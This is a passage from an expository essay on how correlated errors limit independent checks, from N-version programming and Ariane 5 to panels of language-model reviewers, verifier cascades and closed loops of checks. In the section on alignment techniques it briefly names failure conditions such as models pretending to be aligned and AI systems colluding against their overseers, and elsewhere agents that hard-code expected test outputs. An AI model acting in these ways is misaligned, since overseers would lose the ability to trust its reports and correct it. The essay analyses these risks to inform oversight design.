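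One of Knight and Leveson's hypotheses was that some parts of any problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistakes. If so, keeping the programmers apart can't remove this cause of shared mistakes, because they are all solving the same problem. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment.

Supporters of the voting method disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Their original conclusion was fairly modest: voting might still help, though less than the assumption of independence predicts, and other programs might behave differently.

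Recent work suggests that the problem carries over to AI. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They found joint failures on 429 tests, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the required smallest circle that contains them. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, also found related failures among programs written by different models, on 224 problems.

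Experiments like these can refute independence more easily than establish it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. They also consider subjective arguments too weak to justify it.

### A backup with the same software

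On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other was a standby backup. They had identical hardware and software.

The backup unit shut down first, when its software tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which was too small to hold it. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit shut down for the same reason. The main computer treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

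The backup was a reasonable protection against the faults its designers had in mind. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that the programme's culture was to address only random hardware failures, and a random failure in one unit doesn't make the other unit more likely to fail. But the second unit added no protection against a software error. Two checks can be independent for one kind of error and identical for another, so a claim that they are independent means little unless it specifies the kind of error.

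Different software might not have saved the Ariane 5 rocket. The code in its inertial reference units came from Ariane 4, on which the number that overflowed could not get that large. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, but the project partners had agreed to leave its trajectory out of the specification for the units. The specification also required a unit to shut down after any exception. A second team working from the same document could have written quite different code and still lost the rocket.

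Different evidence would have been more useful. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals from the expected Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the fault. It also recommended including reviewers from outside the project and having reviewers examine "the substance of arguments" rather than just confirm that someone had done the verification.

### A fresh session or a different model

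Someone who wants a second opinion on a model's work can open a fresh session with the same model or use a different model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these options in 900 review sessions.

Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Song then had each artifact reviewed three times under ten conditions. Opus was the reviewer in four of them, either in the original conversation (for a first or a second pass) or in a new session (with or without the original request). The other six used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash, again with or without the request. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors.

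Before the analysis, Song excluded 14 failed calls and one run of 30 sessions. Nearly all the findings in that run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been real model output.

A fresh session made little difference. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors a review finds with the share of its findings that are correct. Opus scored 28.6% in a fresh session with only the artifact and 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference well within chance. Reviews in the two settings also found much the same errors. Their findings overlapped by 60%, compared with an average of 52% between two fresh sessions. A second pass in the same conversation scored 21.7%, worse than a fresh session.

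In the first run, adding a review from a different model looked better than adding a second review from the same model. One fresh Opus review and one GPT-5.4 review, each given only the artifact, together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two fresh Opus reviews found 64 (42.7%). The difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22.

GPT-5.4 is a different model from Opus and may also be a better reviewer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing models. On its own, GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in that run, as many as the two Opus reviews combined. If ability explains the whole gain, two GPT-5.4 reviews should do about as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 artifacts where every call succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The confidence interval for that 4.1 percentage point gain runs from −2.1 to 10.3, so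 the data fit both no benefit from mixing models and a fairly large one.

The results for weaker reviewers also point to ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from a different developer than Opus, but scored only 24.0% with the request and 27.0% without it, no better than Opus in its own conversation. Song suggests an experiment that varies both the model that writes the artifacts and the model that reviews them. If GPT-5.4 wrote the artifacts and reviewed them once, and a second review by Opus then added more than a second review by GPT-5.4, greater ability would be an unlikely explanation.

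Even the mixed pair was far from independent. Opus missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If those misses had been unrelated, the two models would have had about 54 in common, but they had 65. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

There are two other reasons for some caution about the headline figures. Both figures are the highest in their range. Across different combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Opus reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Also, the matching program searched for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have missed some of their correct findings.

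A more basic limitation is that Opus planted these errors deliberately, so the experiment can't directly show whether a model overlooks the mistakes it makes by accident, which Ghanem's test would measure. Song also analysed public data on errors that older models had made in their own answers. A mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more of those errors than two reviews by the same model, which is indistinguishable from no gain.

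The study gives some reason to add a capable second model, especially for prose. On the tutorials, all six conditions with another model scored higher than all four with Opus. On code, a fresh Opus session scored highest. But every reviewer read the same artifact, and any model can find only the errors that the artifact or the model's own general knowledge reveals. A second model reading the same log would therefore be little help with the forged invoice.

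### Tests by the author, and a calculator

Some engineers already try to separate the AI that produces work from the AI that checks it. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in March and April of that year. One of them, a telecom architect, argued that AI-generated code and AI-generated guardrails must be separate, for the same reason that developers shouldn't write the only tests of their own code: "Otherwise you test what you implemented and not what you should."

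Suppose a company requires a second signature on invoices above €10,000, including tax. A model misreads this as the amount before tax, and writes both the payment code and its tests on that basis. An invoice for €9,000 plus €1,800 in tax goes through with one signature, and every test passes. If the model had read the policy correctly and merely used the wrong variable in the code, the tests would probably have caught the error, because running them provides new evidence about what the code does. But running them provides no evidence about what the company meant, so they can't reveal that the model misread the policy.

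An agent may also write code to suit the tests. One practitioner in the study wanted evaluations to check whether agents "cheat" by hard-coding the expected outputs instead of solving the problem. Tests written by someone else give some protection against a misreading, but they don't protect against code written to suit them if the agent can read them.

The practitioners differed in how much separation they used. Those in educational technology and financial analytics described checking one model's output with another. Bosch and colleagues describe the telecom architect's principle as stricter, because the generator and its guardian are developed and trained independently and have separate architectures. The guardian is then free from the generator's influence as well as different in origin, although both could still work from the same wrong data. This separation is also expensive, since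 it can require duplicate models, segregated data and more complex infrastructure. The interviews are good evidence of what experienced engineers recommend, but they do not measure how many errors the separation prevents.

A calculator is an easier case because it is an almost perfectly independent check on the planner's arithmetic. It has no training data in common with the planner, and whatever makes a language model slip in arithmetic doesn't affect it. Ghanem argues more generally that deterministic tools and formal proofs don't share a learned model's blind spots, for the kinds of error they cover. But the calculator works with whatever numbers the planner enters. If the forged invoice lists eight pumps at €2,300 each, the calculator confirms the total of €18,400 but can't check whether the company ordered eight pumps.

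The four cases differ on nearly every sense of independence:

| Check | Unrelated errors | Different evidence | Different origin | Free from influence | Separate organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh session | Unlikely | No | No | From the conversation, yes | No |
| Different model, same log | Partly at best | No | Yes, though training data may overlap | Not if the checked component writes the log | Only if someone else runs it |
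| Tests by the model that wrote the code | For slips, but not for misreadings | Yes, about what the code does | No | No | No |
| Calculator | Yes, for arithmetic | No | Yes | Not if the checked component enters the numbers | No |

### Techniques that would fail together

AI developers face the same problem when they combine whole safety techniques in the hope that one will work where another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

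Dung and Mai compare seven techniques under seven conditions that could make them fail:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety, in money or in performance.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Collusion: AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
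- Evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: a model draws dangerous lessons from its alignment training.

Their ratings are as follows:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Training rewards outputs that people rate highly | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
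| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | A model rates outputs using written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
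| Iterated amplification | A person splits a task among weaker AIs, whose combined skill then trains a stronger one | Cost, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost; capability and collusion are unclear |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training methods, but they share five failure conditions. A developer who uses all three may therefore get much less protection than three independent techniques would give. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which share only one failure condition, generalisation. They don't know whether the two are compatible in practice because, as far as they know, nobody has built debate into the training of a state-of-the-art model.

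The ratings are tentative, and the paper is not always consistent about them. Its discussion calls generalisation a key weakness of representation engineering in one place and treats the technique as free of that weakness in another. The paper also says that systems trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, although it rates the technique as free of both. Adding those two would give iterated amplification four failure conditions instead of two.

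There seems to be no published reply to the analysis. One could object that a shared condition is weaker evidence than a shared failure. Debate and human feedback both become less reliable if judging work is as hard as doing it, but they might still go wrong on different questions. Two techniques that share none of the seven listed conditions could also fail together for another reason. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for AI guardrails, gives shared infrastructure as one such reason, along with shared training data, base models and policy categories. Adding layers can't reduce the risk of a joint failure below the risk from a cause common to all of them. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is probably most useful as a list of common causes to look for before counting two techniques as two layers of protection.

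## How much protection checks give when they share errors

Real checks fall somewhere between the two extremes in Dung and Mai's example, where failures are either unrelated or perfectly correlated. For two checkers, a short formula shows where they fall, given each one's error rate and the correlation between their errors.

### Two checkers and one false claim

Only a false claim can be falsely accepted, so consider a set of false claims, such as forged invoices. The first checker accepts a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂. Let E₁ be 1 when the first checker accepts a forgery and 0 otherwise, and define E₂ the same way for the second. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both accept, so its average is the rate of shared false acceptances.

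The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is the shared rate minus p₁p₂. The correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

shared rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that two checkers with unrelated errors would have by chance. The second is the extra overlap from correlation.

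Suppose each checker accepts 10% of forgeries, so the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%. If the errors are unrelated, both checkers accept 1% of forgeries. If ρ is 0.3, they both accept 1% + 0.3 × 9% = 3.7%. If ρ is 1, the second checker accepts the same forgeries as the first, so both accept 10%. Out of 1,000 forged invoices, the company would pay 10, 37 or 100.

A correlation of 0.3 between the two auditors' errors nearly quadruples the number of forgeries that get through. Once the first auditor has accepted a forgery, the second accepts it 37% of the time instead of 10%. The second auditor is still worth having, since it stops 63 of every 100 forgeries that the first accepts, though you would expect 90 from multiplying the error rates.

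### Why another model family may help so little

People often advise picking a checker from a different model family than the model it checks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this advice with the two-checker formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether fixed statements were true. The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the five datasets included simple factual statements, reading comprehension and film reviews.

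The comparison of model families uses probes, which are small classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by reading a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families, but the rate at which both accepted a false statement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the rate at which both accepted a false statement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

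The formula explains most of this. Two of the five families had only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed-family pairs, so the comparison is fairer without them. With the first type of probe, the correlation term then falls from 4.9% of false statements in same-family pairs to 3.8% in mixed-family pairs, while the chance term stays at about 5%. Mixing families therefore reduces only one of two similarly sized terms, by about a fifth. The gain of about one percentage point disappears when the two models must also be of similar size. It is also far smaller than the differences between individual pairs, whose shared error rates ran from 0.5% to 29%.

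Accuracy matters more because improving it shrinks both terms. In the example with two auditors, lowering ρ from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces the shared rate from 3.7% to 2.8%. Halving each auditor's error rate while keeping ρ at 0.3 reduces it to 1.7%. Gorbett and colleagues saw something similar when they compared the first type of probe with the models' own text answers. The probes had fewer shared false acceptances (9.1% against 13.3%) because they were right more often, though their errors were no less correlated.

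Correlation still matters, because a source of evidence that brought ρ close to zero would remove the second term. The result is about switching between current model families, which seems to provide rather little independence.

### How many votes a panel is worth

With more than two checkers, a useful summary is the number of independent votes that would be as informative as the whole panel. Suppose that k votes each have variance σ² and that every pair has correlation ρ. Adding up the k variances and the k(k − 1) covariances, and dividing by k², gives the variance of their average:

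σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k.

The average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

At ρ = 0.3, three checkers are worth 1.9 votes and ten are worth 2.7. However many the company adds, they can never be worth more than 1/ρ, or 3.3 votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators gave. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five judges were already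 worth 1.96.

The effective number of votes describes how steady an average is, which isn't the same as how accurate a majority is. Kohli therefore also simulated a panel whose judges had the same individual error patterns but voted independently. It would have been right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of sentences and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses:

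| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choose the likelier explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choose the better response) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best judge slightly understates the panel's value, because nobody can identify the best judge without knowing the right answers. On the main test, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the vote was 4.5 points more accurate than a judge picked at random would be on average. Tunctürk and colleagues found the same pattern with three models.

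Changing the wording of the prompt or the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the panel's worth to 1.94 votes. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes also helped little. Even methods that used the correct answers to set each judge's weight closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent prediction, except for one unstable method that did better on RewardBench but worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

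Kohli's figures on unanimous verdicts matter most for a human veto. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A person who was sent only the cases on which the checkers disagree would see none of the 29.

Some of the "errors" may reflect questions with no clear answer, since annotators disagreed about many items. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

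Models also share errors on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Forecasts look even less diverse. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula, three such forecasters are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. The paper contrasts this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, although those figures come from earlier research on different questions. Part of any such correlation also comes from the events themselves, because every sensible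 forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

A large panel with shared errors can also look more reliable than it is. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates an evaluator's lasting bias from the noise that varies from one judgment to the next. Twelve evaluators whose biases are correlated at 0.9 reduce bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, but their independent noise falls to 29% of one evaluator's. The panel's scores become steadier but stay almost as biased, so a company can't treat their steadiness as evidence that they are right.

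### Why correlations between pairs are not enough

The correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose a third auditor joins the first two, again with a 10% error rate and a correlation of 0.3 with each of the others. Any two of them then both accept 3.7% of forgeries. All three might never accept the same forgery, because whenever two are fooled, the remaining one objects. Or every forgery that fools two of them might also fool the remaining one, so that the group accepts 3.7% and the third auditor adds no protection. Both possibilities fit the same error rates and pairwise correlations.

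Chen (2026) proves this in general in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and measures how much it matters. Chen gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs of AI models predicts only 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even its lower end is above the prediction.

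This rate also limits the score of any rule that picks one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by choosing the most suitable model for each question. If all the models are wrong on the same 5.2% of problems, no such rule can score above 94.8%. Chen finds that among groups of models of similar quality, the group with less correlated errors does better, but adding more models does not by itself produce that benefit.

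### Hard cases make separate programs fail together

Knight and Leveson's hypothesis about hard problems can explain why checkers that never communicate fail on the same cases. Eckhardt and Lee worked out the mathematics in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum published in 1985, the year before Knight and Leveson's experiment. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls their paper the first major breakthrough in the statistical modelling of software diversity.

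They imagine a large population of programmers who all write a program for the same task. For each input, let θ be the share of those programs that fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ², since their authors worked separately. Averaging over all inputs gives

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the rate expected if the programs failed independently. The second is zero only if every input that comes up is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than if their failures were independent, even though no programmer saw another's work.

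Suppose the average failure rate is 10%. If θ is 10% for every input, two programs fail together on 1% of inputs. If instead θ is 50% for a fifth of the inputs and zero for the rest, they fail together on 0.2 × 0.5² = 5%. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.44 in the formula for two checkers, all of it due to differences in difficulty between inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee apply this to majority votes. In one example, they assume an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000 and a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs. A vote among five programs reduces failures about a hundredfold, while independence would predict a factor of more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs, where five would be enough if failures were independent. On any input where more than half of the population of programs fails, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong.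 They chose the spread of difficulty for illustration, because there were hardly any measurements at the time.

Their argument also affects how to read Kohli's result. Kohli's simulation accounted for difficulty by sorting items into three bands according to how much people disagreed about them, and this explained only 6.8% of the gap on the main test. With ten bands it explained 13.5%, and on some other datasets up to about a third. Items within a band may still vary a lot in how hard they are for models, so it isn't clear how much of the overlap comes from shared training and how much from hard questions. For a company relying on the panel, the distinction matters mainly when it tries to fix the problem.

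### Errors that survive one check tend to survive the next

Unlike a vote, a chain requires an answer to pass every check. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, a theoretical paper about systems built around language models, Han (2026) explains why even ten checks in a row might not catch almost all errors.

The model starts with a set of answers, half of which are right. In its simplest version, the checks never reject a right answer. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check. An obvious mistake might have an α of 5%, and a subtle one 95%. Given α, the results of the checks are independent. This setup describes one checker run several times, or a set of closely related checkers.

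A wrong answer passes k checks with probability αᵏ. The share of all wrong answers that survive is the average of αᵏ, which Han writes as mₖ. If p₀ is the share of answers that were right to begin with, the share of right answers among those that pass is

p₀/(p₀ + (1 − p₀)mₖ).

For k = 2, mₖ is the average of the squared probability of fooling the checker. The corresponding average in Eckhardt and Lee uses the squared difficulty of the input.

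In Han's main example, α averages 30% and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3. Of 1,000 wrong answers, the first check catches 700. Answers with a high α were much more likely to get through, so the remaining 300 have an average α of 51%. The second check therefore catches only about half of them and leaves 153. The third catches 38% of those, the fifth about a quarter of what reaches it, and the tenth about a seventh. The share falls because earlier checks have already caught most of the easy errors, not because the checker has become worse.

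| Checks | Wrong among accepted answers, if independent | Wrong among accepted answers, if ρ = 0.3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% | 20 |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | About 3,000 |

The two columns agree after one check, so an operator who measures the first check correctly can still misjudge the error remaining after the tenth by a factor of 3,000. If the checks are independent, doubling their number roughly squares the remaining error, so 1% becomes 0.01%. In Han's example, once there are many checks, doubling their number only cuts the remaining error to about a third.

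### The ceiling set by a blind spot

In the example so far, every error has some chance of being caught, so enough checks would eventually catch nearly all of them. A blind spot removes that possibility. Suppose that a share s of wrong answers passes every check with certainty. As k grows, the other wrong answers disappear and mₖ falls towards s, but never below it. The share of right answers among those accepted therefore can't exceed

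p₀/(p₀ + (1 − p₀)s).

No number of checks can improve the odds that an accepted answer is right by more than a factor of 1/s.

Suppose the company receives 1,000 invoices, of which 900 are honest and 100 are false. Twenty of the false ones use an account number that a fraudster has already gotten into the supplier file. Every auditor that relies on this file accepts these 20. Each auditor has a 30% chance of accepting each of the other 80, independently of the other auditors. No auditor rejects an honest invoice.

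One audit passes 944 invoices: 900 honest ones, the 20 false ones in the blind spot and about 24 other false ones, so 4.7% of the payments are wrong. Five audits in a row leave the 20 and, on average, 0.2 of the other false ones, so 2.2% are wrong. A hundred audits would still leave the 20, and the error rate would still be 2.2%. An accountant who saw the first audit pass 44 of the 100 false invoices, and assumed that later audits were independent, would expect only 1.6 false invoices to be left after five.

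Phoning the supplier on a reliable number would reduce errors far more than the last 95 audits. If this exposed 18 of the 20 forgeries, the error rate would fall to about 0.2%. Han likewise advises that once errors are strongly correlated, a company should spend money on a different kind of check, such as a tool or another source of evidence, instead of on more checks of the same kind.

Adding more checks can make the accepted answers less reliable when the checks sometimes reject right answers. In another of Han's examples, a check accepts wrong answers 30% of the time and right ones 67% of the time on average, and both rates vary from answer to answer. The share of right answers among those accepted rises from 69.0% after one check to 78.7% after five, then drops to 62.3% after twenty, because few right answers can pass twenty checks in a row but the errors that are hardest to detect still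 can.

The correlation is much easier to measure than the blind spot. Estimating the correlation requires a set of errors that the system really made and two verdicts on each. Detecting a blind spot requires many more verdicts, because an error that passes 97% of the time looks almost the same as one that always passes. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per error were barely enough to distinguish the two, although the first case has no ceiling and the second can never do better than 91%. With fifty verdicts per error, the difference was clear.

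Han has tested the theory only on simulated data, so the figures in the table show what a correlation of 0.3 would do, not what happens in any real chain. The model also applies only to interchangeable checks, such as a hundred audits of the same file, and not to a mixture of audits and phone calls.

### Errors a model leaves in its own work

Han cites Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) as evidence that blind spots are large, but misreports its 64.5% average as the share of a model's own errors that survive its self-check.

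Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and recorded how often the model still reached the right answer. The gap is the relative drop between the two rates, so a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply would have a gap of 1 − 28/80 = 65%. The average gap across 14 open models was 64.5%. Since the errors were identical, the models evidently knew enough to correct many that they left uncorrected in their own replies. Tsui calls the gap a blind spot, although it compares two rates and doesn't identify errors that a model never catches.

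Tsui had also inserted the errors, so they were not the models' own. When models made mistakes themselves and left them uncorrected, the experiment showed each mistake to the model as if it came from the user, and the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. These percentages are lower bounds on the share of errors a model could have caught in its own output, and they are much smaller than 64.5%.

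When one component passes its output to another for review, the reviewer receives it as someone else's text. This should avoid the gap that Tsui measured, even if both components run the same model, but it only helps with errors the model can recognise. If the model doesn't recognise most natural errors in anyone's text, reviewing in a fresh session will add little, which fits what Song found.

The gap also seems easy to reduce. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank it by 89.3%, and fine-tuning one small model on about 5,300 examples that contained corrections shrank it by 76%. In reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, the gap was small or negative, so the headline figure is probably a poor guide to current systems that use such models. When two components lack the same knowledge, the problem is harder to fix, because neither a prompt nor a new session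 supplies the missing fact.

### Whether better models share more mistakes

Two large studies from 2025 suggest that models' errors overlap more as the models improve. If so, AI checking would become less independent just as people come to depend on it more.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed slightly more. But pairs of accurate models also agreed more than pairs of weaker ones, even after allowing for company and, where it was known, architecture. The same held when 20 models rated how well résumés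 matched job descriptions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure, which subtracts the agreement two models would have by chance given their accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Mistakes were more alike in the more capable groups. Question difficulty probably doesn't explain this trend. Strong models may fail only on the hardest questions, but Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

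Both studies also show that a model grading another's answers without an answer key tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

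These comparisons are between models that existed at about the same time, and they don't follow one developer's models as they improve. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the result. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong in the same way, and these false errors will make up a larger share of a strong model's total because it makes fewer real ones.

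Checkers' errors can become more correlated even as the total number they share falls. Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.2. By the formula, 7.2% of false claims get past both. If better models each accept only 5%, but with a correlation of 0.5, 2.6% get past both. The system is safer, but the second checker now misses 53% of the first one's errors, up from 36%. Better models could therefore let fewer false claims through while making each extra checker less useful and the remaining errors harder for other models to find.

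### From test questions to payments

The formulas apply to any pair or panel of checks, but the correlations were measured on particular models and tasks. Nearly all come from questions with a known answer, where every model reads the same text. None of these studies measured what happens when one checker has evidence the others lack. Their results therefore provide little information about a phone call to a supplier, and it would be a mistake to assume that the call's errors correlate with the auditors' at 0.3 or 0.4.

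Most of the tests also ask models to choose between fixed answers. This can hide shared failures, because a model that doesn't know the answer may still guess the right option. Chen gave models the same graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. Without options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of questions, clearly more often than with options. A payment agent's work is mostly open-ended. Its auditors also judge another component's output instead of fixed statements, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated in that setting.

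Models have also changed since these studies. Kim and Goel used models available by early 2025, and Kohli's panel included GPT-4o. Chen's pool is newer, but models have improved a good deal even since June 2026. Their error rates have probably fallen, but their errors may have become either more or less correlated.

All of these rates are averages over questions that were not chosen to deceive the checker. A fraudster who knows how the company checks its invoices can submit only those that fall in the blind spot. For those invoices, the shared rate of false acceptance is close to 100% rather than 3.7%, whatever the average correlation is.

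A company could measure how often all its checkers accept a false invoice by testing them on past invoices that later turned out to be false. This requires no assumption about how the checkers' errors are correlated, but it does require many such invoices. If the company tests 50 and the checkers never all accept the same one, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

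## Whether a closed loop of checks can justify its own verdicts

To test its checkers on past forgeries, a company has to know which invoices were forged, and it can't learn that from the checkers that accepted them. It might learn it from outside, for example when the real supplier calls to ask why it hasn't been paid. A closed loop has no such outside source. The auditor and the monitor can approve each other's work, but it isn't obvious that this gives the company a reason to believe either of them.

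The problem is much older than AI. Someone who makes a claim can give a reason for it, then a reason for that reason, and so on. The reasons can go on for ever, return to one already given, or stop at something with no further reason behind it. Philosophers trace this trilemma to Agrippa, a Greek sceptic who argued for suspending judgment and probably lived in the first century CE.

The same three options apply to checks. A company could add auditors without end, have the first auditor check the last, or rely on the last one unchecked. No company can run an endless chain of audits, and a chain that stops needs to end in something reliable, such as a proof or a measurement. A loop is appealing because it seems to avoid both problems, since it is finite and every part of it is checked.

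The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains why a plain circle of reasons fails. If someone doubts C, and the reason for C is B, and the reason for B is A, then C can't be the reason for A, because C is still in doubt. Coherentists, who hold that beliefs can support one another, have a better version of the circle. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, if they fit together well enough, rather than passing along a line from one belief to the next. Each belief then gets its support from its place in the system.

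A company might say the same of its payment system, since the invoice fits the purchase order, the account fits the supplier file, and the components' logs fit each other. But two old objections to coherentism apply. Fit between beliefs is internal to the system, so it's unclear why beliefs that fit together should match the world. Systems that contradict one another can also be equally coherent. The company's records fit together just as well after the fraudster's change to the supplier file as before.

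Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. This makes their theories partly foundationalist, since those beliefs have some support that does not come from other beliefs. The equivalent for a system of checks is to add an outside reference, which means the loop is no longer closed.

The case against a loop that stays closed has three premises:

1. Every check in the loop depends only on the record.
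2. The record can be the same whether the claim is true or false.
3. Agreement between checks adds support only if each check already has some credibility of its own.

If all three premises hold for a claim, the loop's acceptance gives no more reason to believe the claim than the record did before the checking began. By definition, a closed loop's checks depend only on the record. The other two premises need an argument, and they don't hold for every claim.

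### Two situations that leave the same record

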